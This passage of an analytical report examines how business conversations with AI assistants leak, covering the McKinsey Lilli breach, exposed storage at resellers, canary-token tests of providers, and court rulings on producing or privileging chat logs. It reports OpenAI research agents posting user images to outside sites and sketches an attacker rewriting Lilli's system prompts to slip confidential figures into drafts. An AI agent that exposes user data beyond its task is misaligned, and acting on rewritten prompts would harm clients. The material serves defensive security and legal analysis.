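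McKinsey (2026) replied on 11 March that it had fixed the problem within hours. It said its investigation, conducted with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts can both be right if the agent counted the messages without reading them. CodeWall counted what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey described what it believed anyone had accessed. CodeWall says it accessed only the minimum it needed to confirm each flaw. It did see some live data, including an employee's identifier, but that isn't client data. If it had opened many of the messages, it would almost certainly have seen client matters, since consultants use Lilli for client work.

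There is no public evidence that anyone opened the files in McKinsey's system, although several reports treated file names and file contents as the same thing. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reported that CodeWall claimed access to a list of 728,000 file names. A person close to McKinsey told the paper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall wrote in its own post that the records included direct download addresses, but did not establish that those addresses worked without a login. It also told the Financial Times that its agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the problems.

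The file names could still do damage. If the company buying Fabrikam had hired McKinsey, a rival bidder who saw a spreadsheet called "Fabrikam offer, final range" would know that an offer was coming, even without being able to open it.

There are reasons for caution about both sides' claims. CodeWall was looking for customers (its post ends with an invitation to get in touch), and it published no screenshots or sample records. Its message count is higher than Lilli's published use would suggest. At 500,000 prompts a month, with one answer each, Lilli would produce a million messages a month and need almost four years to reach 46.5 million, but it had existed for little more than three years at most. Use may have grown well beyond the published figure, or the count may include messages that Lilli's software generated in the background. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read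 and amended the post before publication, so McKinsey had a chance to object to the numbers.

McKinsey's finding about other intruders can only apply to the period its logs cover, and the company has not said how long that is. Lilli had been running for over two years when CodeWall found the flaw. According to the sceptical commentary, the nine days between discovery and publication were also too short for a complete investigation.

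The agent could read the database and write to it, and the database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape its answers. An attacker could have changed these prompts for every consultant at once, for example by instructing Lilli to include confidential figures in its drafts in the hope that someone would send the drafts to a client. CodeWall says such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but that depends on how the owner has set up the database's own logging.

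D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the way in was an ordinary web application flaw, and that nobody needed to trick the model. In this account, AI mattered because the flaw gave access to the chats, prompts and search settings. That seems right, and it means a company can test its assistant thoroughly for prompt injection and still lose the whole archive through a missing login check.

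### Open storage at companies in the middle

Many businesses use models through an intermediary, which may then hold their conversations. 302.ai, for example, gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini through one service. In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left a storage bucket (an online folder) on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to anyone. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files.

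Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the 22.72 terabytes, so the total size is a poor measure of how much confidential business data was exposed. The smaller, more sensitive part included more than 144,000 chat logs, under 1% of the files, which each recorded the user's prompts, the answers, the model, the time and the cost. About 26,000 ZIP archives held conversation summaries and the files users had attached. Cybernews also found documents that people appeared to have uploaded for private analysis.

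Some of the logs came from the customer support chatbot of a well-known sex doll maker, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no sign that criminals had copied the files. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company.

The exposure did not involve the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or the other model developers. But even the strictest promises from a model developer would not have protected the copy of business customers' conversations held by 302.ai, the intermediary.

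A consumer app called Chat & Ask AI, which also passes requests to other companies' models, had a similar flaw on a larger scale. 404 Media reported that an independent researcher named Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile apps, so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user. Unlike CodeWall, Harry reported extracting and analysing a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. This is stronger evidence that the chats were readable, and it means that at least one outsider had copies of some of them.

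Codeway fixed the error within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Harry then found the same flaw in 103 of 200 iPhone apps he tested. The rate among all apps would be lower if he chose ones that looked vulnerable, but the mistake is clearly common.

Model developers can also leave stored chats exposed. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that contained chat histories and required no password. Companies that build chatbots for others can expose data too. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) describes a publicly accessible storage bucket at WotNot, a start-up with a reported 3,000 business customers. The bucket contained identity documents, CVs and medical records.

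### Shared links, browser extensions and stolen tokens

Conversations can also leak when the database is secure. The simplest way is for the user to publish one, as happened with the shared ChatGPT chats that appeared in Google's results in 2025. OpenAI could withdraw the option that allowed this, but it could not recall copies that people had already saved. An enterprise account would have prevented this exposure, because its shared links work only inside the company's workspace.

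Browser extensions can read a chat once it appears on the screen, even if the provider delivered it securely. Checking an extension when an employee installs it is not enough, because whoever controls the extension can change it later. In December 2024 attackers took over the extension of Cyberhaven, the data security firm that measures employees' use of AI. Darktrace, another security firm, says they used phishing to get a malicious application authorised. The altered extension was active on 25 and 26 December, when few people were at work to notice.

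The same attackers compromised more than 30 other extensions with over 2.6 million users. Darktrace thinks they wanted money and targeted accounts on social media advertising and AI services. It does not describe them copying chats, but anyone who takes over an AI account can usually read its chat history, and an extension with permission to run code inside web pages could copy conversations directly.

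Attackers can also get in by stealing access tokens. When the analyst connects an assistant to a cloud drive, the drive's provider issues a token that lets the assistant open files without the analyst's password. The assistant's supplier may store tokens for thousands of customers. A thief can use them to access each customer's account as the assistant, and changing a password does not always cancel them.

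An intrusion at Vercel, a website hosting company, shows how far a problem with one connected application can spread. Intelligibberish (2026), a weak source, reports that Vercel contacted the AI company Context.ai and published the identifier of a suspicious application so that other organisations could check whether they had approved it too. Someone using the name ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered what they said were Vercel's access keys, source code and database contents for $2 million, and shared a sample of about 580 employee records. Vercel said that attackers had compromised the credentials of a "limited subset" of its customers. The seller did not advertise any chats, so this is evidence about the method rather than a known theft of conversations.

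Tokens can also leak from chat logs. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* describes an open server at Vyro AI, which makes the image app ImagineArt. The server held several days of logs, including tokens that an attacker could have used to take over accounts and read chats from long before the logs began.

### Prompts that leaked despite a promise not to store them

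Most of these cases show that a stranger could have read the conversations, but Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, designed a test that shows when a stranger did. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the firm put canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a fake secret, such as a password or a web address, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Each token appeared in only one prompt, so when somebody used it, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

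According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos ran its test from July to November 2026. Attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three providers that host AI models, none of which knew about the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos sent a couple of hundred cloud keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and attackers stole every one of those requests. The provider had rejected some of the requests before they reached a model, so Dragos believes the attackers were copying requests as they arrived.

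If that is correct, zero data retention could not have helped, because the thief took the prompt before there was anything to delete. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a zero data retention flag. The setting reduces the stored data that a later intruder could steal, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is already watching the traffic from copying prompts.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, removed three of them on 22 November. It also stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for zero data retention. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the ones Dragos caught.

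Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI models offered the lowest price and recorded the requests they received. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a login page by hand.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero data retention. An opened link doesn't prove that anyone stored the prompt, since software could have opened it automatically on arrival. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, its link appeared in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so someone must have stored the prompt.

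The method is convincing, and better than a survey or a count of open servers. Its main weakness for a buyer is that Dragos has not named the providers, so a company can't check whether it uses one of them. The couple of hundred stolen keys are also a tiny part of two million prompts. The results do not give a rate of theft for any provider, and they are weak evidence about enterprise accounts bought directly from OpenAI or Microsoft.

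### Is it safer to build or to buy?

McKinsey built its assistant and 302.ai's customers bought theirs, and both archives were open to strangers. Each choice removes some risks and adds others.

| Choice | What it removes or reduces | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build the chat platform, rent the model | Public sharing links, and the provider's long-term store of chats if zero data retention works | The company's own mistakes in logins and databases, and system prompts that an intruder could rewrite |
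| Build the platform and run the model | Copies at a model provider | Model servers that strangers may be able to reach |
| Buy an enterprise account | The work of writing and securing the application | A store that also holds other customers' chats, and subcontractors the buyer may not know |
| Buy through a reseller | Separate contracts with each model developer | Another company with a full copy of the conversations |

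The main argument for building an assistant in-house is that the company controls how long it keeps conversations and can inspect the logs itself after an incident. It also avoids bugs that show one customer's chats to another. But it has to write every login check itself, and few people will test its work. Researchers constantly attack Copilot and ChatGPT, and Microsoft or OpenAI can fix a flaw for all customers at once. Only McKinsey was looking for the problem in Lilli, and despite its resources, the flaw apparently lasted more than two years.

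A company that builds its own platform may still send data to outside suppliers. McKinsey's former technology chief told The Stack in 2025 that Lilli used OpenAI's models and ranked search results with a tool from Cohere, another AI company. CodeWall counted 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages passing through outside AI services. McKinsey may have had strong contracts with those suppliers, but it still had to trust them with the data.

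A company can avoid outside suppliers by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but this only helps if it secures them. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, of which only 2% required a login at the web address. This is good evidence that people forget to require a login. But many of the endpoints may be experiments with no company data, and a model server does not always keep conversations, so the scan gives little indication of how much business data is exposed.

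In *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (Zorz, 2026), Jaushin Lee, who runs the security firm Zentera, says that dividing a network into separate zones matters more than adding security tools. Zoning would limit what an intruder could reach from a badly protected model server.

Stored conversations can leak through a supplier that the product's buyers did not choose. Fireworks AI is a supplier to Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. In *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in November that the second security incident at Fireworks AI had exposed some chats from Notion's AI assistant, along with other customer data. A Notion customer could have reviewed Notion's security carefully and still missed this risk, which is why some buyers now ask for subcontractor lists and audit rights.

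Providers can also expose data without being hacked. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its research agents had posted 53 user images to outside image-hosting sites, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026). The number is tiny for a service as large as OpenAI's, but OpenAI said it could not trace the images to individual users, so a company with a picture of a prototype in its chats would be unable to find out whether it was affected.

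Nobody has compared how often assistants that companies build and those they buy leak, and the known cases are a poor guide. Researchers can find open storage buckets by scanning the internet, but flaws in an internal platform usually become public only if someone attacks it and then discloses the attack. CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because the firm publishes a policy on how outsiders should report flaws. Companies without such a policy may have the same problems and never hear about them.

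For most companies, an enterprise account bought directly from a large provider is probably a safer place to store conversations than a platform they build themselves. McKinsey could afford better testing than most companies and still missed a basic flaw. Building makes more sense for a company with its own software security team and a strong reason to keep control, such as a law firm that has promised clients to limit who handles their papers. A cheap reseller is the hardest choice to justify for confidential work, because it creates another copy of the conversations, held by a company the customer often knows little about.

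Companies that build their own platform can keep it off the public internet, so that employees have to connect to the company network first. This would probably have stopped CodeWall's agent, which started with only a domain name, but it would not stop someone who had already broken into the network.

Deleting old conversations also limits what a leak can expose, whoever runs the system. If Lilli's 46.5 million messages had built up evenly over 30 months, deleting chats after 90 days would have left about 4.7 million for an intruder to find. Companies that have to keep records for longer because of a regulator or a lawsuit could still move old conversations to separate storage that the chat application cannot open, so that a flaw in the application would expose only the recent ones.

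## Can courts or opponents obtain what a company told an assistant?

A company's opponents in a lawsuit can demand its chats with an assistant, and they may get legal advice normally protected by privilege, the rule that keeps lawyer-client communications out of evidence. Deleting old conversations protects a company only if the provider erases them too. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to stop erasing users' chats, which were possible evidence in a lawsuit that newspapers had brought against it.

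### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations, which accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, wanted users' chats to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and broke its privacy promises to users. Wang refused to narrow it days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection, MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025) reported.

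The order did not apply to every customer. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the accounts it covered, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) lists the accounts excluded from a later order to hand over chats.

| Customer | Deleted chats kept from May 2025 | Chats in the sample handed over |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Possibly |
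| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Yes | No |
| API without zero data retention | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

The order covered Team, a product for businesses, so paying for a business account was not enough to escape it. Enterprise customers were excluded, but Wang did not clarify this until 27 May, two weeks after the order. Customers with zero data retention had the simplest protection, since OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve.

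The Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), an order both sides agreed to in October, ended OpenAI's duty to set aside new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October, OpenAI wrote that only a small legal and security team could open this data, which dates from April to September 2025. April is probably included because chats that users deleted that month were still waiting out the usual 30 days when Wang issued the original order.

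Another exception in the agreement covers accounts associated with 89 internet domains, mostly news sites, that the newspapers listed. OpenAI searched for these accounts and must keep preserving their output, wherever the users are. An opponent who can persuade a court may therefore be able to single out one organisation's accounts, and an employee who registers a personal account with a work email address makes that account easier to find.

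### The order to hand chats over

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had drawn them at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so they were chats it was keeping anyway. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chats in the ordinary course of business.

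OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the newspapers and hand over only those. Wang refused, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. Wang's order gave the newspapers' side every chat in the sample, whatever its subject, including any about Fabrikam, which OpenAI's proposal would almost certainly have excluded.

Wang reasoned that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, because it had removed identifying details and the case had a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with confidential material. She repeated this in early December when she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before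 it introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The risk to any one company from such a sample is small. If OpenAI held 20 billion eligible chats, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection, and an analyst with 50 chats had about a 5% chance of having at least one selected. The newspapers' lawyers have no interest in takeovers and are not allowed to use the material for other purposes. But removing the user's details would not necessarily remove the name Fabrikam or the price, and the analyst's employer would probably never learn that the chat had left OpenAI.

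### Why a defendant's chats with Claude were not privileged

A company's opponents are a bigger worry. In American civil cases, each side must give relevant documents to the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Prosecutors can also seize documents with a search warrant.

Bradley Heppner, a former executive, faced charges of defrauding investors in the listed company GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, searched his home and seized about 31 of these documents. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) describes the Claude account as a consumer version.

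In *United States v. Heppner*, the judge ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later (Rakoff, 2026). He tested the documents against the three requirements of attorney-client privilege: the communication must be between client and lawyer, be confidential, and be made to get or give legal advice.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the privilege claim. The chats were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found the third requirement, that the chats be for the purpose of getting legal advice, a closer question. Heppner had meant to talk to his lawyers, but they hadn't asked him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the reports to the lawyers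 afterwards could not make them privileged.

A footnote in the opinion may matter more to companies than the main ruling. Heppner's lawyers said that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff answered that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by telling any other outsider. By that reasoning, an employee who pastes a lawyer's memo into a personal chatbot account may lose the privilege for its contents.

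Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, a separate rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that the rule exists to protect lawyers' thinking and didn't cover reports Heppner had written on his own initiative.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that commentators exaggerated the decision when they wrote that using AI automatically waives privilege. The opinion supports Venable on one point. Rakoff suggested that the result might have differed if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then have counted as their agent, as an accountant they hired might. He did not consider an enterprise account. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that he also left open what happens when a company's legal department provides its own private AI tool.

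### The rulings that protected AI chats

On the day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Michigan, reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). The defendants had asked for everything about the use of AI by Sohyon Warner, who was suing them without a lawyer. Patti wrote that the work product rule protected the material. A person loses that protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and he called ChatGPT and similar programs "tools, not persons". His view of AI was only an alternative ground, because he had already denied the request for being filed too late.

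In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado case about an employee's dismissal, Dominguez Braswell (2026) addressed *Heppner*. She pointed out that the federal rules for civil cases protect material prepared by a "party", with or without a lawyer. Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers but acted without them, while the Colorado plaintiff represented himself. She also disagreed that using an outside service ends confidentiality, because nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's computers and nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all their privacy.

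Two state courts followed in June. In *Tate*, a dispute over the buyout of car dealerships, a Texas judge privately read a businessman's ChatGPT conversations and protected some of them as work product. *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product* (Martínez, 2026) reported that they were personal conversations and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection. The plaintiff still had to disclose which of the other side's documents had gone into the tool, according to *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026). The next day a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, the law firm Jones Walker reported.

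These decisions conflict with *Heppner* less than the headlines suggest. They concern work product in civil cases, and they do not treat a chat with an assistant as a conversation with a lawyer. The judges disagree mainly about whether people who prepare for a lawsuit on their own get any protection, and about how much a provider's privacy policy matters. All of them sit in trial courts, so none binds the others. The Texas ruling is only a minute entry, a short note of the decision.

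Some AI records are not protected from disclosure. A federal judge held that the prompts an expert witness's team used to select documents for her review were part of the basis for her opinions, and that her side had to disclose them. Her team had not kept a complete set, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

### Other people's confidential documents

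Companies also receive confidential files from opponents and business partners, and courts have begun to restrict the use of AI on them. Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibits training on it, limits disclosure to what the service needs, and lets the user delete it on request. She recognised that this ruled out most cheap or free tools, and that enterprise accounts might qualify. A stricter order in the Kansas case *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* keeps all discovery material, confidential or not, out of open AI tools, according to *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026). Smith's employer, Everlaw, sells a closed alternative to such tools.

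On 2 December 2026 another Kansas judge applied this kind of restriction to an assistant that finds files by itself. Airbnb was suing Alan Tillman over a trademark, and he kept its confidential files on his own hard drive. He let Codex, an OpenAI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, work in the folder that held them. The protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before he submitted such files to an AI tool, but he argued that he had never uploaded anything.

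*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland's ruling that giving an AI agent access to a folder counted as submission. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's costs for the sanctions motion. His account was at least Business level, but he still had to certify the safeguards. He admitted he could not vouch for what the provider kept in its backups.

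The ruling is new, and the district judge could still change it. If other courts follow it, a company could break a protective order just by saving an opponent's files where its assistant can search them.

### What lawyers owe their clients

The American Bar Association said in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that before lawyers enter a client's information into a generative AI tool, they must assess who might see it, both inside and outside the firm. If the tool learns from what users enter, lawyers need the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers should also understand the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who does. The opinion is advisory, since the states regulate lawyers.

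Since *Heppner*, lawyers have had a reason to warn clients about what the clients themselves type into chat assistants. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) advises firms that withhold these chats to record that the user expected confidentiality, and that the chat reflects a lawyer's advice or that a lawyer directed the work. These entries would help only if they were true when the user wrote the prompt, so the lawyer's instruction must come before the prompt.

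### The Fabrikam documents in court

Suppose the purchase collapses and Fabrikam's owners sue the analyst's company. They ask for every document about the price, including chats.

The analyst's questions about the spreadsheet are ordinary business records. The analyst didn't write them to a lawyer or for a lawsuit, so neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applies, whichever type of account the analyst used. With an enterprise account, the company can find the chats in its own logs and must hand over the relevant ones. With a personal account, it has to rely on the analyst to produce them. The analyst may have deleted them, which could look like destroying evidence if a lawsuit was already likely.

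The type of account matters more if the analyst also pasted in the company lawyers' memo on whether competition authorities would block the deal. With a personal account, Fabrikam's owners could cite Rakoff's footnote and argue that the company had waived its privilege. The company could reply that the privilege belongs to it and that a junior analyst had no authority to waive it, since the US Supreme Court held in 1985 that this power rests with a company's management. With an enterprise account, the company could also point to a contract that forbids training and restricts disclosure. Those terms should counter much of Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality, though no ruling described here decides the point. The contract would not make the analyst's own questions privileged, because the assistant is not a lawyer.

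The analyst's notes are more likely to be protected if they are written after the owners threaten to sue. In a civil case, a court that followed the Colorado and Texas reasoning could protect them even if they were in a personal account. But the analyst would be safer working at the written request of the company's lawyers, because that could also satisfy a judge who agreed with Rakoff.

If the company kept no chats at all, prosecutors might ask it to justify that choice. On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess companies' compliance programmes. A company that chose zero data retention should expect them to ask why that setting suited its risks and what other records it has of its AI's actions, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. The guidance creates no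 new legal duty, and a company can address both questions by having the provider store nothing while it keeps its own log. It would then choose how long to keep the Fabrikam chats, but it would have to stop deleting them once a lawsuit looked likely.

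## Which deployment patterns predict leaks?

Nobody has published the comparison needed to tell whether personal accounts make leaks more likely. A researcher would have to count leaks over the same period at companies that allow personal accounts and at similar companies that block them. If, for example, 30 of 1,000 companies that allow them had a leak in a year, against 10 of 1,000 that block them, allowing them would be associated with three times the risk. Without the figure for companies that block them, the 30 leaks would show very little. Separately, a company in a lawsuit will probably find chats harder to protect if an employee typed them into a personal account.

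The companies being compared also have to be similar in other ways, especially size. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly study for the UK government's science and technology department, found that 69% of large UK businesses and 42% of the smallest reported a cyber breach or attack in the past year. Suppose connected assistants had no effect on breaches, but 70% of large businesses used one and only 10% of the smallest did. In a sample of 100 large and 900 very small businesses, about 54% of those with a connected assistant would still report a breach or attack, compared with 43% of the rest, because more of the businesses with an assistant would be large.

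The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes a random probability sample that includes businesses with and without breaches, which is suitable for a fair comparison. But 51% of the businesses that had any breach or attack had only phishing, so the breach rate mostly measures phishing. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of those had practices to manage its risks. The government's summary of the findings doesn't compare how often businesses with and without those practices had breaches.

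### What IBM counted

The most quoted figures on AI incidents come from the yearly *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a breach. IBM pays for the research, analyses it and publishes the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Ponemon held 3,558 interviews, about six per organisation, according to *Policy without control* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), a critical reading of the report. IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products of the kind the findings favour.

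In the 2026 edition, 21% of organisations that had already suffered a breach reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. The share reporting an incident involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%. These figures don't measure how common such incidents are among all companies.

The figures also cover more than leaks. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* defines a breach as an event in which confidential records are "potentially put at risk", so an open folder that no outsider viewed could qualify. In the 2026 edition, only 49% of shadow AI incidents caused data loss or compromise, about 21% of the sample. The others may have disrupted work or hurt the organisation's reputation.

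Organisations surveyed for the 2025 edition were asked whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. IBM then wrote that such incidents "accounted for 20% of breaches", but an organisation's incident may have had nothing to do with its breach. For example, a manufacturer that lost customer records to a phishing email could truthfully answer yes if it had separately caught an employee pasting contracts into an unapproved chatbot.

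Ponemon studies only mid-sized breaches. Those in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The spreadsheet of flood victims in New South Wales, which affected 2,031 people, would probably have been too small to include, and the 144,000 chat logs that 302.ai left open would probably have been too many. If a rival bidder obtained the Fabrikam valuation, the leak would not be included in the study because it involved only one document, however much money it cost the buyer.

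Some of the rise from 13% to 21% may come from a change in categories. In 2025 IBM listed five kinds of AI incident, and none of them was a cloud misconfiguration. In 2026, 27% of the organisations with an AI incident blamed a cloud misconfiguration. If none of those organisations would have reported an AI incident under the 2025 categories, the comparable figure for 2026 would be about 15%. The obvious explanation for the rise in shadow AI incidents is that more people use AI. The share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices tripled in a year in Verizon's data, while shadow AI incidents in IBM's data roughly doubled, so the number of incidents per user may have fallen. IBM also draws a new sample each year, which makes any trend uncertain.

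The people interviewed, who include chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff, describe their own organisations' failures. In the 2025 edition, 8% of organisations didn't know whether they had had an AI incident and 11% didn't know about shadow AI. Of the roughly 78 organisations that had an AI incident that year, 24%, or about 19, reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying a model. That is a high number for a technique known mainly from research, and some respondents may have used the term for any case where an AI tool revealed something it shouldn't have.

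IBM discloses the limits of its sample. Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and it did not test whether those that declined differed from those that took part. The researchers believe the sample has too many organisations with mature security programmes.

The most serious limitation is that IBM's sample included no unbreached organisations. Suppose two-thirds of breached companies had employees using unapproved AI tools. If two-thirds of unbreached companies did too, the tools would not predict breaches. If only one-third did, companies with unapproved tools would have four times the odds of a breach. IBM's sample can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't support the claim in IBM (2025) that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached".

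Another IBM figure, often cited in articles about the risks of AI at work, concerns the tools attackers use. One in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware, and these cost $6 million on average. A company could suffer such an attack without using an AI assistant itself. Security Management's headline gives $6 million as the average cost of any breach, which was actually $4.99 million.

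### Do access controls go with fewer incidents?

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) allows a rough comparison of organisations with and without access controls on their AI. All 602 organisations in its sample had a breach of some kind, but most had no AI incident. Of those that had one, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, while 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

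Of 602 organisations, about 126 (21%) had an AI incident, and about 10 of those (8%) had proper controls. About 241 of the 602 (40%) used controls. If the two questions about controls measured the same thing, about 4% of organisations with controls had an incident (10 of 241), compared with about 32% of those without (116 of 361). That eightfold difference would be extremely large for an ordinary security measure.

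But the two questions probably did not measure the same thing. ComplexDiscovery explains that "proper" meant two controls on the models themselves. Role-based access gives people access according to their jobs, and multifactor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The 40% counts organisations that applied any access controls. A company that put a shared password on its assistant might belong in the 40% and still lack proper controls.

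IBM has not published how many of the 602 had proper controls, and the result depends heavily on that number.

| Organisations with proper controls | AI incidents among them | AI incidents among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 241 (40%, everyone with any controls) | 4% | 32% |
| 120 (20%) | 8% | 24% |
| 48 (8%) | 21% | 21% |

In the last row, the controls make no difference. This would be true if one in five of the organisations with any controls had proper ones, which seems low but not impossible. IBM confused having proper controls with having any in 2025, when it reported that 97% of organisations with an AI incident "lacked proper AI access controls" but wrote in its press release that they had no AI access controls in place.

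Hindsight could produce a gap even if the questions were identical. After an incident, investigators look for whatever let the intruder in, and a company that has just learned of a flaw in its access controls is less likely to call them proper than one that has had no incident to investigate. In January 2026 McKinsey would probably have described the access controls on Lilli as good, but by March it knew that 22 endpoints needed no login. If 40% of the 126 organisations (about 50) would have claimed proper controls before their incidents, 40 of them would have had to change their minds to leave only 10. That is a large shift for hindsight alone, but hindsight and the difference in wording together could account for most of the gap.

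The calculation may also understate the difference. Some of the 361 organisations without controls may have had no AI systems, so they couldn't have had an AI incident. If there were 100 of them, the rate among the remaining 261 would be 44%. But companies that control access to their AI probably do other things well, such as patching their servers, and those practices could be preventing the incidents instead.

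IBM called wider attack paths a predictable result of the missing controls, according to Security Management. That makes engineering sense, since a system without access controls is easier to enter. Such controls probably prevent some AI incidents, but the eightfold difference is not a reliable measure of their effect.

### Does IBM's study favour building or buying?

IBM concluded in 2026 that the way a company manages its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it. In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, 29% of the organisations with an AI incident traced it to AI that a vendor ran as an online service, 26% to models they had trained themselves, 26% to open-source models and 19% to vendor software on their own premises. In 2026, IBM again reported similar incident rates for open-source and vendor deployments.

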